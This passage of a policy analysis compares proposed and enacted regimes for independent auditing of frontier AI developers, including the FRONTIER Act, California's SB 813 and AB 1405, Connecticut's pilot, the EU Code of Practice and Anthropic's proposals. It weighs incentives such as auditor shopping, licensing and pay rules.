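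In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a much longer draft called the Great American AI Act. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea, with twice-yearly audits by licensed IVOs. The draft also gave IVOs immunity from claims for losses.

The draft would have applied the IVO requirement to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The new bill exempts many of these developers and requires only the simpler compliance audit of them. That makes sense if skilled evaluators are scarce, because the few available could focus on the companies most likely to build the most capable models. But a smaller company could still build a dangerous model, and nobody outside it would have to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

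Two other changes look like losses. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the IVOs, received $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and been allowed to pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan. Employees punished for reporting violations of federal AI law could have got their jobs back with double back pay. The summary of the new bill mentions neither comparable funding nor protection for such employees, and Boeing's history suggests that both would matter a great deal.

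The draft was unpopular mainly because it would have overridden state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause that would have restricted state regulation for three years. The new bill covers fewer subjects, but it would still prevent states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also notes. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois act among the laws this restriction targets. The bill could therefore displace the only state audit requirement before anyone has carried out an audit under it.

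### California's voluntary system

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, although LawAI had described it as a failure. The version that passed is much weaker than the original. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and does not require developers to hire one.

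An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the results. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its relevant funding, but it does not have to report its findings. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology well, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

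Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

Dropping the presumption was probably wise. In the invented example, a developer that bears half the harm runs tests that cost $10 million because it gains an average of $15 million from them. If a certificate halved its chance of losing in court, its gain would fall to $7.5 million and it would skip the tests. Certification would then have reduced testing, unless the IVO insisted on tests at least as thorough. Developers would also have had a strong reason to look for the IVO that granted certificates most easily.

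A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit in the state without registering, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company when their relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, according to a summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*. The rule against negotiating for jobs covers one of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

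These laws regulate auditors but do not yet require anyone to use them. A policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) sees the laws as preparation for later requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's AI law of spring 2026 goes further than California in one respect, by creating a multi-year pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. LawAI reports that certification would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. The pilot could show whether certified companies cause less harm, but only if the state also collects data on similar companies without certificates. Careful companies may be more likely to apply, which would make certification look more effective than it is.

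Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. The state has not set up any IVOs.

### The European Code of Practice

Of these authorities, only the European Union already requires outside testing of models, not just an audit of procedures. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act.

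Signatories must test their models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip the independent evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a lot while only a few hundred people do this work. A developer that offers low fees or too little time might find no willing evaluator, and could still truthfully report that it had searched.

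The code gives some outside evaluators unusually good access. Developers must give them free use of the most capable version of a released model and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning. Developers may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps keep secret tests useful. They include the evaluators' available reports in what they send to the EU's AI Office.

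The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion of revenue, that is $300 million, or 100 times the highest penalty in Illinois. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator gains nothing by finding a flaw.

### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside developers' offices, and let the government block risky training. Anthropic could then no longer withdraw the access it now gives evaluators voluntarily.

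Anthropic had been circulating a less demanding bill in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Politico published the bill in October and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. This would make it easier for small organisations to take part, but the government could not punish an evaluator for missing a flaw by revoking its licence. The government could have blocked a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the decision afterwards, which seems better suited to an emergency.

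The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it. Neither the plan nor the bill is law.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement and status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who receives the findings | What the evaluator gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary, auditors due by 31 December 2026) | Developer | Developer | None specified | Board committee | No set reward or penalty |
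| Illinois audit (law, from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Required by the act | Developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | No set reward, and the fines are for developers |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor (bill) | Developer | Developer | Records, staff and systems reasonably needed | Developer, then the government, and the public in redacted form | Pay from the developer can't depend on the result |
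| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Probably the developer | As above, without redactions | Government and developer together, then the public in redacted form | Can lose its licence over a missed failure, but is immune from most lawsuits |
| California IVO (law, criteria due by 2028) | Whoever wants an assessment | Usually the assessed company | None | No rule on individual findings | Pay can't depend on the result, and misconduct can end its designation |
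| EU Code of Practice (in force) | Developer | Usually the developer | Released models, including versions with few safeguards | Developer, then the AI Office | No set reward or penalty |

Who receives the findings affects how easily a developer can shop for a good result. Under the accord, a company could consult three auditors and show its board only the most favourable report. Under the FRONTIER Act, every IVO report would reach the government, so a developer could not hide a bad one.

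A developer could still choose an IVO known to be lenient, or replace a strict one. The bill's section on IVOs sets no minimum contract and no limit on dismissing an IVO. If six developers qualified and three IVOs shared them equally, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income. The bill would require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but an organisation that earns most of its money from two AI companies could hardly do so.

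The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules on funding and conflicts of interest, and could reduce this problem by requiring long contracts that a developer can't end early. The government might need another law to assign IVOs, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do this backcheck. Backchecks would work best on a random sample of reports, because an IVO that expected one only after an accident could be careless most of the time.

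### The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs argue that legislators and officials usually understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. LawAI explains that these supporters want the state to choose a level of safety and private organisations to compete to work out how to measure it. Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets", in which governments license the private regulators and developers must pay for their services. Dean Ball supports a similar system and compares it to bank supervision.

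The argument about speed is strong because an IVO could write a new test within weeks of learning about a new kind of flaw, while a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete. Private organisations can offer higher salaries than most governments, which should help them recruit from a small pool of experts.

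Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market in verification. Fathom has a stake in the model's success. It says in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that it developed the model, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill.

Competition is the weakest part of the case for IVOs, because developers would be their customers. LawAI, which prefers compulsory insurance, objects to IVOs for this reason, and the leniency of competing American garages shows the worry is realistic. A licence sets a minimum standard, but competition would give IVOs more reason to just meet it than to exceed it.

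The government would have to recognise lenient IVOs before it could revoke their licences, which is the safeguard supporters can point to. If officials know too little to evaluate a model, they may also be unable to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

This objection is serious but not decisive, because checking an evaluator's work can be easier than doing the evaluation. Officials could test whether IVOs find planted flaws, or have two IVOs assess the same model and investigate any large disagreement. The government would still need some experts of its own to design these checks. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licences and for a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent in practice.

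Even well-run licensing can't make evaluation more reliable than the available methods allow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring different expertise, but that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. If a licensed IVO used a poor test, the public would trust the results more than they deserved.

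### Pay that depends on findings

California and the FRONTIER Act both restrict pay that depends on results. The rules are evidently meant to stop developers from paying extra for a clean report, but they also affect bonuses for finding flaws.

The FRONTIER Act's ban covers payments from a developer to its compliance auditor, so a government or a pooled fund could still pay that auditor a reward for each confirmed flaw. The bill has no equivalent rule for IVOs and leaves their funding to regulation, so the Under Secretary could allow or forbid such rewards.

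The California law covers the terms of "any payment", whoever makes it. Read literally, it would prevent a designated IVO from accepting a foundation's reward for finding a flaw in a model it was assessing. It might also rule out a bonus for accuracy like the one in Gujarat. The agency that writes the criteria could permit such a bonus by treating it as pay for the quality of the work, because it does not favour either verdict.
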